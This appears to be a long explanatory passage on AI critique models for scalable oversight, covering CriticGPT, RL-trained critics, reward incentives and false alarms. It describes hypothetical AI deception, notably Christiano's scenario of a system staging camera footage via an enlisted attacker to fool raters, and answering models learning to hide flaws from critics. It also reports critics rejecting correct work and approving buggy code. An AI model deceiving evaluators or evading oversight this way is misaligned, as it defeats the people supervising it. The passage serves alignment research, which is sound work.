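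Real critics are limited too. A real model suggests "/safedir2" because it has learned that programmers often make this mistake, not because it has searched 10⁵⁴ file paths, and it may miss a flaw that resembles nothing in its training. Training then pushes the answering model toward answers for which this critic finds no valid critique, and some of those answers will still be flawed.

The labeler therefore learns much more from a valid critique than from the critic's silence. Suppose 30% of programs have a serious flaw, and a critic finds the flaw in 60% of those and never raises a false alarm. If it reports a flaw, the program is certainly flawed, but if it reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only from 30% to about 15%. A critic that found 95% of the flaws would lower it to about 2%. Both figures assume the flaws stay the same. If the developer rewards programs that pass, the answering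 model may learn to make the kinds of mistakes the critic misses, and silence will then be weaker evidence that a program is sound.

The hierarchy also leaves out how long a task takes in practice. It classes reading a long novel as easy because the work grows only in proportion to the length, but few labelers have twelve hours for it. It also cannot explain why a critique would help with a short summary that a labeler could check alone in ten minutes. If critiques help there, the more likely reasons are that people get tired, skim or overlook things.

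### Questions that critiques do not simplify

Saunders and colleagues concede that for some tasks, no form of help is simpler to judge than the task itself. Their example is how to solve climate change, which may raise complex economic questions that may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. Suppose a model recommends a carbon tax, and a critic objects that the tax would cost more jobs than the plan assumes. To check this, the labeler needs an economic forecast, which depends partly on how much damage the climate will do. Asking another critic to examine the objection leads back to the original question. Other objections to the same plan could be easy to check, such as that it counts one power station's emissions twice, but correcting the arithmetic would leave the main judgment as hard as before.

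Some flaws are also difficult to put into words. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular cat is not a dog. Saunders and colleagues accept that their approach does not help when the model cannot say what is wrong with a bad answer, and that this may be a core difficulty of the problem. In their experiments, models seemed to detect some flaws in summaries without explaining them.

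Leike discusses a more serious case, in which an AI system predicts very accurately how a new drug will affect the body but cannot explain how the drug works. People could run trials, but the trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear. A critic that understood no more than the first system could not describe those side effects.

Leike would handle flaws of this kind by putting the burden of proof on the answering model. The critic can point out that evidence is missing without explaining what is wrong with the answer, and the developer can then reject it. This keeps out hidden flaws but also rejects some good answers, including perhaps an excellent drug. Leike accepts that this loss could be substantial. He thinks it would matter less for AI safety research, where the system would not have to compete in a market.

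When labelers want different things from an answer as a matter of taste, none can meet the standard "no valid critique exists". If one labeler wants a summary to cover the minor characters and another wants it half as long, every possible summary is open to a critique that some labeler would accept. Developers can instead ask how serious each critique is, but they still have to decide whose complaints count. Saunders and colleagues also see a possible benefit of critiques here, because each labeler could pick out the ones that matter to them without having to think of them all.

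### Planning for the worst case

Despite these exceptions, critiques appealed to researchers who worried that a very capable AI system might deceive the people judging it. Paul Christiano, who had proposed iterated amplification, describes his approach to this problem in *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021). He proposes a way of training AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he can, he looks for a better method. He wants one that works however neural networks turn out to behave, and he put the chance of finding one that appears to work at 25–50%.

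Ordinary human feedback fails this test. In his story, an AI system predicts what a set of cameras will show if it follows a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for the plan they would rate highest. But it understands the world better than they do. One plan might include an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, who takes over the cameras and feeds them a staged scene. The scene can look better than anything that could really happen, so people give it the highest rating. Watching the video more carefully would not help, since nothing in it looks wrong.

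Christiano argues for training assistants to point out consequences of a plan that people have not noticed, and he counts amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as versions of this idea. The person does not have to be as capable as the system that made the plan if an assistant with ability similar to that system's can turn the hidden problem into something the person can investigate. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) makes the same point about models that might mislead their supervisors or hide information, and calls for "equally smart" assistants to point out what people miss.

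Christiano did not think this was enough for the worst case. The system may have learned to predict events outside the cameras' view, such as which program is running on a distant computer, through a training process too complex to divide among assistants. The assistants then cannot tell the person what is happening there. Developers who refuse to rely on these predictions fall behind competitors who do, but if they rely on them, the system can again choose a plan that ends with staged videos.

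OpenAI's team had a more modest aim. Leike wrote in 2022 that recursive reward modeling only had to work long enough for people to supervise AI systems that do research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He expected it to stop working eventually, but those systems could then help find something better.

In its August 2022 plan, OpenAI also wanted methods that could handle very creative solutions. Its example was move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which Leike and colleagues describe as a move no human would have recommended, and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. Labelers would miss such ideas if they rejected everything unfamiliar, but they would be easy to fool if they trusted anything clever. A specific objection gives them a better basis for judging an answer than how strange it looks. But OpenAI warned in the same plan that assistance could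 amplify even subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant. The risk grows if people hand over more of the work, and OpenAI's long-term aim was for assistants to do all the intellectual work of evaluation while people only communicated their preferences.

### The original case in six claims

The case for critiques, as its supporters presented it, rests on six claims:

1. Unaided graders will fail. They will miss more of the flaws as models take on harder work.
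2. Critiques are easier to check than answers. This has to be true of the critiques that matter most, and not only of complaints about spelling or arithmetic.
3. Critiques make graders more accurate. Labelers have to catch more real flaws without being talked into too many false ones.
4. Better grades make better models. Saunders and colleagues left this for later work. They studied how critiques affected labelers but did not train a model on the assisted ratings.
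5. The step can be repeated. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that an assistant's work is easier to evaluate than the work it helps to judge, and that the same is true of the assistant's own assistant, and so on.
6. The method holds even when the answering model is misleading. Such a model would put its flaws where the labeler and the critic are least likely to find them, or where the labeler is least able to confirm a critique.

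## How critics are trained

OpenAI has published two ways of training a critic. In 2022, its researchers had labelers write critiques and trained a model to imitate those critiques. For CriticGPT, in 2024, labelers inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the critic through reinforcement learning. Since 2025, many researchers have trained critics without labelers by rewarding a critic when its advice leads to a better answer, such as a program that passes its tests.

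### Imitating people's critiques

Saunders and colleagues worked with summaries that each cover one aspect of a text. In one example, the question is about the setting of a story in which a quiet king does all the work himself. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, but the story's last words identify the king as Steve from the video game Minecraft.

A single model learned five tasks from material like this:

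| Task | What the model writes | In the Minecraft example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | a summary of one topic | the story is set in a medieval kingdom | 6,235 |
| Detect | whether the answer has a flaw | yes | 31,279 |
| Critique | one specific flaw | the summary should mention the video game | 15,277 |
| Judge a critique | whether the critique is valid and helpful | yes | 41,724 |
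| Revise | a better answer | the kingdom is in Minecraft | 14,323 |

The counts cover only these one-topic summaries. The training data also included 19,194 critiques from other summarizing and question-answering tasks. In half of the revision examples, the model did not see the critique, so it also learned to improve an answer without a critique.

Most of the tasks start from something a model has written, so the researchers collected the data in three rounds:

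1. Labelers wrote questions about a text and answered them. OpenAI trained a first model on these answers.
2. The model answered more questions. Labelers rated each answer from 1 to 7, listed its flaws with the most serious first, and often revised the answer to fix them. Each critique had to name a single problem, and the instructions ruled out vague complaints such as "This answer could be better".
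3. A model trained on those critiques wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each new answer, and labelers marked the ones that were valid and helpful.

An answer counted as flawless if the labeler wrote no critique of it. If a labeler overlooked an answer's only flaw, the answer entered the training data as an example of a good one.

The model was trained by ordinary imitation to predict what the labelers had written. Each example gave the text, the question and the answer, then asked whether the answer had a flaw, and the critique followed the word "yes". After training, the probability the model gives to "yes", as a share of the total for "yes" and "no", measures how likely the answer is to be flawed. Writing "yes" for the model forces it to produce a critique even of an answer it would otherwise have labeled as having no flaw. A similar score for helpfulness can be used to pick the best of several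 critiques.

Saunders and colleagues trained one model for all of these tasks because a separately trained critic may lack information that the answering model has, including information about what is wrong with its answers. They expected a jointly trained critic to recognize any mistake that the answering model could recognize. Using one model also let them compare how well it detects flaws with how well it explains them. The drawback is that both roles share the same gaps in knowledge.

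Labelers found the trained model's critiques helpful more often than those of an InstructGPT-style model that had only received instructions or a few examples, but they found critiques by people helpful considerably more often than the trained model's. Saunders and colleagues also point out that a model trained by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. It would probably never point out the security hole from section 3, which no programmer knows about. To learn to do that, the critic needs people's judgments of its own critiques, which reinforcement learning uses.

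### One bug's path through CriticGPT's training

CriticGPT also reads a question and an answer and writes a critique, but McAleese and colleagues changed where the flaws came from and how the critic learned. In their example, a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer builds each inner list separately, with the line `return [[] for _ in range(n)]`.

A labeler changes this line to `return [[]] * n`. For n = 3, both versions return `[[], [], []]`, so printing the result doesn't show the difference. But the edited version makes one inner list and refers to it three times. If the user adds 5 to the first inner list, the original version gives `[[5], [], []]` and the edited version gives `[[5], [5], [5]]`.

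The labeler writes an explanation of the bug, as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. They then check that the bug is hard to find by having an existing critic review the edited code three times. The labeler can submit the bug if the critic misses it at least once, and otherwise has to think of a subtler one. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler. OpenAI updated the critic twice while collecting the data, so labelers first had to write bugs that ChatGPT would miss, and later bugs that an early version of CriticGPT would miss.

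The same labeler next compares four critiques of the edited code. Three come from models, and the fourth is the labeler's own explanation of the bug. Suppose that critique A only complains that the function's name, `n_lists`, is not very descriptive. Critique B explains the problem with the shared list but adds, wrongly, that the function crashes when n is 0. The labeler rates each critique on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 usually means "I'm unsure". In simplified form, the ratings might come out like this:

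| Rating | What the labeler judges | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the known bug | whether it describes the inserted bug | no | yes |
| Comprehensive | whether it covers every clear and severe problem | no | yes |
| Nitpick | whether it has at least one unimportant complaint | yes | no |
| Hallucinated bug | whether it reports at least one problem that does not exist | no | yes |
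| Overall | how good it is compared with the others | probably lower | probably higher |

The form also asks how concise the critique is. OpenAI separated these questions because a critique can be partly wrong and still be the more useful one, as B is here. For the overall rating, labelers had to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. They did not know which model wrote which critique, but they could recognize their own, which they tended to rate more highly than an independent labeler would. Even so, they sometimes preferred a model's critique.

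The rest of the process is ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, and the critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, is trained to score well under that reward model. The finished CriticGPT also searches through several candidate critiques and picks one. The token counts that McAleese and colleagues report imply about 7,300 programs with inserted bugs, 22,000 model critiques of those programs, and 5,700 unmodified programs.

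### What a known bug adds

A labeler who compares critiques without knowing of a bug in advance has much the same problem as one who compares programs. If they haven't noticed the shared list, they cannot tell that critique A missed it. They may also struggle to check obscure claims, or prefer a critique for its style. Many ordinary answers have no serious flaw, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little. When the labeler knows about a bug in advance, they can at least judge fairly clearly whether each critique caught it.

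Labelers agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. When comparing critiques of ordinary low-rated code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed substantially more often when the code contained an inserted bug and they had its description.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse, both on inserted bugs and on detected bugs, the natural errors that labelers had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. The researchers suspect that disagreements among labelers led to a worse reward model, but the experiment cannot distinguish this from the possibility that unmodified code has fewer serious flaws to learn from. The researchers used GPT-4 instead of people to fill in the ratings and gave no figures, so the result supports using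 inserted bugs but does not show how much they help.

To measure the benefit of the training as a whole, the researchers trained critics of different sizes and compared them with ChatGPT models of the same sizes that were only asked for a critique. The smallest critic used about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute, which is the computation spent on a model's first and largest stage of training. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and so did models trained as critics. If the trend for the ChatGPT models continued, they would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the trained critic.

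The 30-fold figure is an extrapolation beyond the largest model tested, and McAleese and colleagues call it naive. It is also based only on inserted bugs, the kind the critic had trained on, so it probably overstates the method's benefit. Inserted bugs were on average more severe and harder to find than detected bugs, and some kinds of error were much rarer among them. The critic learned to omit many of those kinds from its critiques. On detected bugs, the version without the search procedure could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, which had received more training overall.

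That version of the critic also did better on detected bugs than a ChatGPT model that had received a similar amount of training. It found more of the real problems and made fewer spurious complaints. So what the critic learned from inserted bugs carried over to natural ones, but unevenly.

### Having models insert the errors

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, which could make the bugs more like the errors that models make on their own. *SPC* (2025) does something similar with written reasoning. One model, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step in a solution to contain an error, which a critic has to find.

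Another model, rather than a labeler, tests whether the new step is wrong by continuing the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. If at least 75% of the first group reach the right answer and none of the second group do, the altered step counts as an error. This check is inexpensive, but it discards any mistake after which the model sometimes still reaches the right answer, so the critic's training data contains few milder errors.

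A model told only to insert a bug may do it clumsily. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) gives examples from a set of bugs made with GPT-4, where some of the faulty code contains the word "bug", which a critic could learn to look for. To get more realistic errors, the researchers trained a model on 10,310 pairs of correct and faulty programs written by people, and had it write only the change that turns the correct program into the faulty one. They used this model to build a test of bug-fixing ability.

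Another option is to collect bugs that AI agents introduce by accident. *BugPilot* (2025) has agents do realistic development work on existing software, such as adding a feature, and keeps the cases where they break something. Models trained more efficiently on these bugs than on deliberate ones. They were learning to fix bugs rather than write critiques, so the experiment doesn't show that the same holds for critics, but it does suggest that using inserted bugs instead of natural ones makes training less efficient.

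### Rewarding the result of a critique

All of these methods need someone or something to identify the flaw the critic should have found. The alternative is to judge a critique by what happens when a model acts on it. *RL4F* (2023), an early example, trained its critic first on written critiques and then with reinforcement learning, using a reward that depended on how well GPT-3 did the task after reading the critique. The training did not change GPT-3.

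Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to programming, where tests can score the result. They took 18,820 problems from programming competitions and used Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, as both the programmer and the starting point for the critic. The programmer writes a solution, and the critic writes several critiques of it without seeing any test results. The programmer then revises the original solution separately for each critique. A critique scores 1 if the resulting program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

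The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares critiques of the same program. Suppose the critic writes four critiques and only one leads to a working program. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful critique is 0.75 above the average and the other three are 0.25 below it. After scaling these differences, the algorithm makes the first critique more likely and the others less likely. If all four revisions pass or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

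At the start of training, very few critiques lead to a working program, so the critic would rarely earn a reward. Xie and colleagues therefore begin with a round of imitation. They show the model the test results, have it write critiques, and then train it to write the same critiques without the results.

On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, this worked well:

| Critic | Solved when Qwen2.5-Coder writes the code | Solved when GPT-4o writes the code |
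|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.4% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 21.0% |
| Trained critic | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| Trained critic, five rounds of revision | 16.2% | 25.5% |

The imitation round alone brought Qwen2.5-Coder only to 8.4%. After this round, the critic's feedback helped fix some programs but also led the programmer to abandon correct solutions on 3.0% of the problems. Reinforcement learning reduced that share to 0.9%.

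The last column is the most interesting for scalable oversight, because the critic came from a weaker model than GPT-4o and had never trained with it. Xie and colleagues present this as evidence that a weaker model can help supervise a stronger one. But the result did not hold on LiveCodeBench, another set of problems, where GPT-4o solved 32.3% alone, 33.4% with the trained critic, and 35.4% with the untrained version of the same critic.

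A critic with this reward also has no direct incentive to describe the flaw correctly. If it misdescribes the bug but gets the programmer to start again and succeed, it earns the full reward. The critic does seem to have encouraged rewriting. The revised programs resembled the originals less than after ordinary self-critique, and on LiveCodeBench 16.6% of them exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% of the first attempts. Advice to use a different method may be useful to a programmer, but it doesn't give a labeler a particular bug to confirm.

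### Helpful advice with poor judgment

A labeler also needs the critic to tell good answers from bad ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewards based on revisions do not reliably teach this. They trained critics for mathematics problems with three different rewards:

| First answer | Revised answer | Reward for a correct revision | Reward for the change | Reward for corrections |
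|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| correct | correct | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| correct | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first two rewards, the penalty for spoiling a correct answer equals the gain for repairing a wrong one. These rewards differ only by an amount that depends on whether the first answer was correct, which the critic cannot influence. The model that answered the questions was already right about 66% of the time on grade-school problems, so a critic could do well by approving everything. The critics became too cautious and left many errors in place. With the reward for corrections, the penalty for spoiling a correct answer is only 0.2, while the gain for repairing a wrong one is 1. Critics trained with this reward pushed for too many changes. Each critic got better at judging either correct answers or wrong ones, but worse at judging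 the other kind.

Xi and colleagues solved this by training in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only if its verdict on the answer is right. In the second, it earns a reward when the revision is correct. The reward for a right verdict remains, with a smaller weight, and a penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage behavior.

They compared this with Xie and colleagues' method on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 7 billion parameters. The model solved 45.7% of the problems without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by the earlier method and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The share of correct verdicts rose from 71.4% to 85.2%. When the researchers told the critics which answers were wrong, so that they only had to give advice, the other methods also improved, because poor verdicts had been limiting their results.

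Several designs from 2026 reward the verdict too. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for a system that detects sarcasm in posts with images. The critic earns one reward for scoring the system's answers correctly and another when its feedback leads a fixed model to a better answer. Feedback that changes nothing earns nothing extra, so the reward does not encourage the critic to pad its comments with generic advice. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses a simpler reward for a model that judges the work of coding agents. The model gets +1 if its yes-or-no verdict matches the unit test results and −1 otherwise. Examples trained with this reward make up 91.3% of the training data, and the rest are worked examples of how to reason towards a verdict.

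In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) train the programmer and the critic together on the same test runs. The critic predicts whether each program will pass and adds a short diagnosis, which can indicate what went wrong when, as is often the case, the test result is only "pass" or "fail". The programmer learns from the critic's signal only when the critic agrees with the tests on the current group of programs. Cao and He report better results on eight sets of programming problems than training without a critic, with fewer training steps and test runs.

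### The price of saying "no bug"

These rewards rely on tests to determine which programs are correct. Tests can prove a program wrong but not right, so a critic can also earn a reward for approving a program whose bug the tests miss. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when such rewards teach a model to stop looking for bugs.

A program made a single small change to half of a set of short Python functions, such as replacing a 1 with a 2, so that each changed function failed a hidden test. The model could label a function correct, or label it buggy and give an input on which it fails. To imitate bugs that tests miss, the reward scheme gave a fixed reward b for "correct" without any check, and a reward r for "buggy" only if the input exposed a bug.

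Let p be the chance that the model's input works when it reports a bug in a faulty function. Saying "correct" earns b for certain, while reporting the bug earns p × r on average. Reporting pays better only if

p × r / b > 1

One of their models started with a 0.735 probability (p) of showing a bug successfully. If a successful bug report and the answer "correct" both earn a reward of 1, trying to show the bug has an expected reward of 0.735, while answering "correct" guarantees 1. The model therefore has a reason to approve code that it could have proved faulty. To reverse that incentive, a successful bug report must earn at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct".

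The experiments mostly followed this rule. Well below the threshold, models almost never reported bugs by the end of training. Above it, no run ended that way, although some models nearly stopped reporting bugs early in training and then recovered. A few runs slightly below the threshold also recovered, because the checks made the models better at exposing bugs and so raised p. Bottman and Oblomkov confirmed this explanation on a set of logic puzzles by replacing the check with a lottery that initially gave the same average reward. Every model below the threshold then stopped making the harder claim.

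However, a developer can't set the reward for bug reports too high. When p × r was three times b, two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct functions and called the rest buggy. When it was twice b, they accepted about as many as before the training. These exact limits come from small models and very short functions, but any reward scheme for critics has to set a reward for reporting no bugs. If labelers confirm the bug reports, p also depends on the labelers. If they often reject a critic's true but difficult comments, the critic has more incentive to report nothing.

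### Tasks without tests

No set of tests can say whether an essay is good. A developer could have a model judge whether the essay improved after a critique, but a capable writer might have improved it anyway. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this by having Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, revise its own writing with different kinds of feedback. The first drafts scored 72.33 on average:

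| Feedback | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement would have happened without any critique. To credit the critic only for its own contribution, Kim and colleagues have a large model read the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision. The model gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the writer followed the critique and whether that weakness improved. They train the critic on this score.

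The critic in the table has 8 billion parameters and learned this way. An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters produced a gain of only 1.49. The researchers also trained critics with simpler rewards. Rewarding better revisions led to a gain of 2.11, and rewarding critiques that looked good on their own led to 1.90. In a separate comparison, larger critics' critiques scored higher for quality, but the revisions were hardly any better. Since a critique can look good without being useful, there is reason to be careful with labelers' overall ratings as well.

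The researchers then trained the writing model on its improved drafts. Three students compared its texts with those of a writing model trained with the untrained critic's help. By majority vote, they preferred the texts from the model trained with the trained critic's help in 35 cases and the other model's in 7, with 7 ties. This check is small, and the reward still depends on a model's opinion. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, picked the same best critique as the first judge for 89.5% of the prompts. This makes it less likely that the choices reflect one judge's quirks, but both models could share a bias, just as labelers can.

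Results can also be a poor guide to the quality of critiques when a task is very long. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics to advise coding agents every five or ten steps, in tasks of up to 150 steps. The critics learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers did not select these critiques by whether the agent finished the task, since this depends more on the agent than on the critic. After imitation training, only 29% of the student's critiques were both correct and specific, compared with 67% of the teacher's. So the researchers had a model pick the best and worst of ten critiques at each point and trained a critic to prefer the better one.

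With these critics, six coding agents, some of them much larger than the critics, solved between 5.6 and 16.0 percentage points more of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. But Gandhi and colleagues needed a strong teacher model, and a company that wants to check its most capable model has no stronger one to use as the teacher.

Critiques written by people are still useful as a source of general criteria. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts these criteria and uses them to train models that judge answers. The criteria also apply to examples for which people recorded only a final choice, so a limited number of written critiques can guide training on a much larger set. The resulting models did better on seven tests of judging answers.

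## Missed flaws and false alarms

A critic can miss a real flaw or report a problem that is false or trivial. Listing more problems makes it more likely to include the real flaw, but also more likely to include something wrong. Throughout their work on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs, and that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

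The trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms is like the one between recall and precision. Recall is the share of real flaws that a critic reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are true. Suppose a program has four bugs. A critic that reports two of them and nothing else has 100% precision but 50% recall. A critic that reports all four, along with six false ones, has 100% recall but 40% precision.

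### A hallucinated bug in encryption code

One of CriticGPT's published critiques contains a hallucinated bug. A participant in Perry and colleagues' study had written two Python functions, one to encrypt a text and one to decrypt it with the same key. CriticGPT raised two specific objections:

- The code loads the encryption library pycryptodome under the name `Crypto` instead of its preferred name, `Cryptodome`. This risks a mix-up with pycrypto, an outdated and insecure library.
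- The code creates an authentication tag, which can reveal whether someone has tampered with the message, but does nothing with it.

McAleese and colleagues state that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but do not say which. The objection about the tag is correct. The encryption function discards the tag, so the decryption function cannot check it and will accept an altered message. The false claim is probably the one about the name, since pycryptodome normally uses `Crypto`, while `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate edition of the library. That objection is still partly right, because pycrypto also uses `Crypto` and the two libraries conflict if a programmer installs both.

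To work this out, a labeler would have to read the library's documentation. The argument that critiques are easy to check applies best to true ones. A labeler can confirm the "/safedir2" flaw with one test, but when a critique describes a bug that does not exist, the labeler has to decide when to stop looking for it.

Nitpicks are usually easier to recognize, though they still take time to read. CriticGPT's critique of the "/safedir" function also included an objection that the function opens files only for reading, which could create "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". The task included no mention of writing to files. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that this critique overstated every issue except the security flaw.

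### Force Sampling Beam Search

OpenAI wanted to control how many problems CriticGPT lists without training it again. McAleese and colleagues did this with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It relies on the format of the critiques, in which each comment follows a quotation from the answer:

1. The procedure starts a critique with the marker that opens a quotation. This forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four different versions.
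2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The procedure reopens both critiques. It deletes the signal that ended the text, along with any last paragraph that quotes nothing, and adds the quotation marker again. The critic now has to find another passage to criticize. It continues each critique in four ways, which gives eight new versions, and the procedure keeps the best two.
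4. Step 3 repeats until there have been four rounds in all.
5. From the critiques of all four rounds, the procedure picks the one with the highest total of reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

If the search makes n versions of each starting point and keeps k critiques after each round, d rounds produce n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] candidates. With n = 4, k = 2 and d = 4, the first round has one starting point and the three later rounds have two each, for a total of seven. Four versions of each make 28 candidates.

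Forcing the critic to quote another passage could easily produce hallucinated bugs, since it must report a problem even when it has no real ones left. The reward model is meant to prevent this by giving a lower score to a critique that adds a false claim, so that a shorter critique from an earlier round can be chosen instead. But the reward model was trained on labelers' rankings, so it may also give high scores to the kinds of false claims that labelers tend to believe.

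The size of the bonus determines how much the procedure favors longer critiques. The reward scores in this example are invented:

| Quoted passages | Reward score | Total with no bonus | Bonus of 0.2 | Bonus of 0.4 | Bonus of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | **2.0** | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | **2.7** | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | **4.0** |

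With no bonus, the critique with two quotations ranks first, but with a bonus of 0.7, the critique with five does, even though the reward model gives it by far the lowest score. McAleese and colleagues tried four sizes of bonus, which gave CriticGPT's critiques an average of two, three, four or five quotations. The standard version of CriticGPT averages four.

As the bonus grew, the critiques became more comprehensive but contained more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. Without the search, CriticGPT's claims were more often true than ChatGPT's, but it could miss more of the detected bugs. The search made up for this. McAleese and colleagues also applied the search to ChatGPT, using the same reward model. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive, with four to seven quotations on average, but were never as precise as CriticGPT's could be.

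Overall, CriticGPT hallucinated bugs and nitpicked less than ChatGPT but far more than people did, and McAleese and colleagues describe its rate as "still quite high". On detected bugs, labelers still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people about 63% of the time. They seem willing to accept some false comments in return for a larger number of correct ones.

Their preferred balance may not produce the best training data. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would, because finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of labels at each setting and training a model on each set, which was too expensive.

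### What false alarms cost

In a hypothetical example, three critics each review the same 100 answers, 20 of which are flawed. A labeler spends five minutes on each flagged answer and approves the rest without reading them.

| Critic | Share of flawed answers caught | Share of sound answers wrongly flagged | True warnings | False warnings | Checking time per real flaw | Flawed answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
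| Cautious | 50% | 5% | 10 | 4 | 7 minutes | 10 |
| Moderate | 70% | 15% | 14 | 12 | 9 minutes | 6 |
| Thorough | 90% | 40% | 18 | 32 | 14 minutes | 2 |

Only 36% of the thorough critic's warnings are true, compared with 71% of the cautious critic's. Switching from the moderate critic to the thorough one catches four more flaws and takes two more hours, or 30 minutes per additional flaw. That is still less than the roughly fifty minutes reviewers in the CriticGPT study took to critique a single answer. If time were the only drawback, the thorough critic would be a good choice.

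But labelers sometimes believe a false warning and mark down a good answer. Suppose they believe one in four false warnings and recognize every true one. The cautious critic then leads to 11 wrong labels (10 flawed answers approved and 1 good answer marked down), the moderate critic to 9 and the thorough critic to 10. If labelers believed only one false warning in ten, the thorough critic would clearly be best. The right setting therefore depends on how well labelers recognize false warnings.

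A critic's usefulness also depends on how many answers are flawed. If only 5 of the 100 answers have a flaw, the thorough critic gives 38 false warnings and catches four or five flaws, and the labeler spends about 47 minutes per flaw caught. A critic that suits today's model could waste most of a labeler's time when used on a more accurate model, unless the critic's false-alarm rate also falls.

### Newer critics reject correct work

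Many recent models rarely miss a bug in a short program, but they often reject correct programs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Each pair had one correct and one faulty design for the same specification, and the models saw one design at a time. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs.

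In some other tests, models are relatively cautious. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), which builds programming benchmarks from public code, compares models with people as reviewers of its material. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice, without being told to look, that some requests for recommendations rest on a false premise.

| Test | Reviewer | Flawed items caught | Sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
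| *RTLReviewBench* | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96% | 2% |
| *RTLReviewBench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13% |
| *RTLReviewBench* | GPT-4.1 | 98% | 59% |
| *SWE-Bench++* | GPT-5 | 37% | 15% |
| *SWE-Bench++* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 62% |
| *SWE-Bench++* | Senior human reviewer | 99% | 31% |
| *RPCBench* | Models tested | 49% | 0.55% |

The tasks differ so much that the rates can only be compared within a test. Even so, the trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms varies between critics. Claude Haiku 5.5 caught nearly as many faulty designs as GPT-4.1 with a small fraction of the false alarms, and the senior reviewer in *SWE-Bench++* did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on both measures. Changing a setting makes a critic more or less cautious, but a more capable critic can miss fewer flaws and also raise fewer false alarms.

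A small change to the output format can also help. Mahmud at first asked models for a verdict followed by a reason. When the models had to trace the design step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points for three of the weaker ones, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. Asking for the same reasoning after the verdict didn't help, because the models rarely changed their verdicts.

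Asking a model several times and taking the majority verdict did not help either. Across three models, 93–94% of the designs received the same verdict all five times. The false alarms had recurring causes, such as a misapplied Verilog rule or a timing requirement that was not in the specification. Labelers who believed such complaints would make consistent errors, which collecting more labels would not correct.

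### When the critic is right and the answer key is wrong

Some criticisms that look like false alarms are correct. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, reported that models often rejected correct programs, and more often when they had to explain the problem and propose a fix, which is close to what a critic does. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found that many of the programs labeled correct had bugs.

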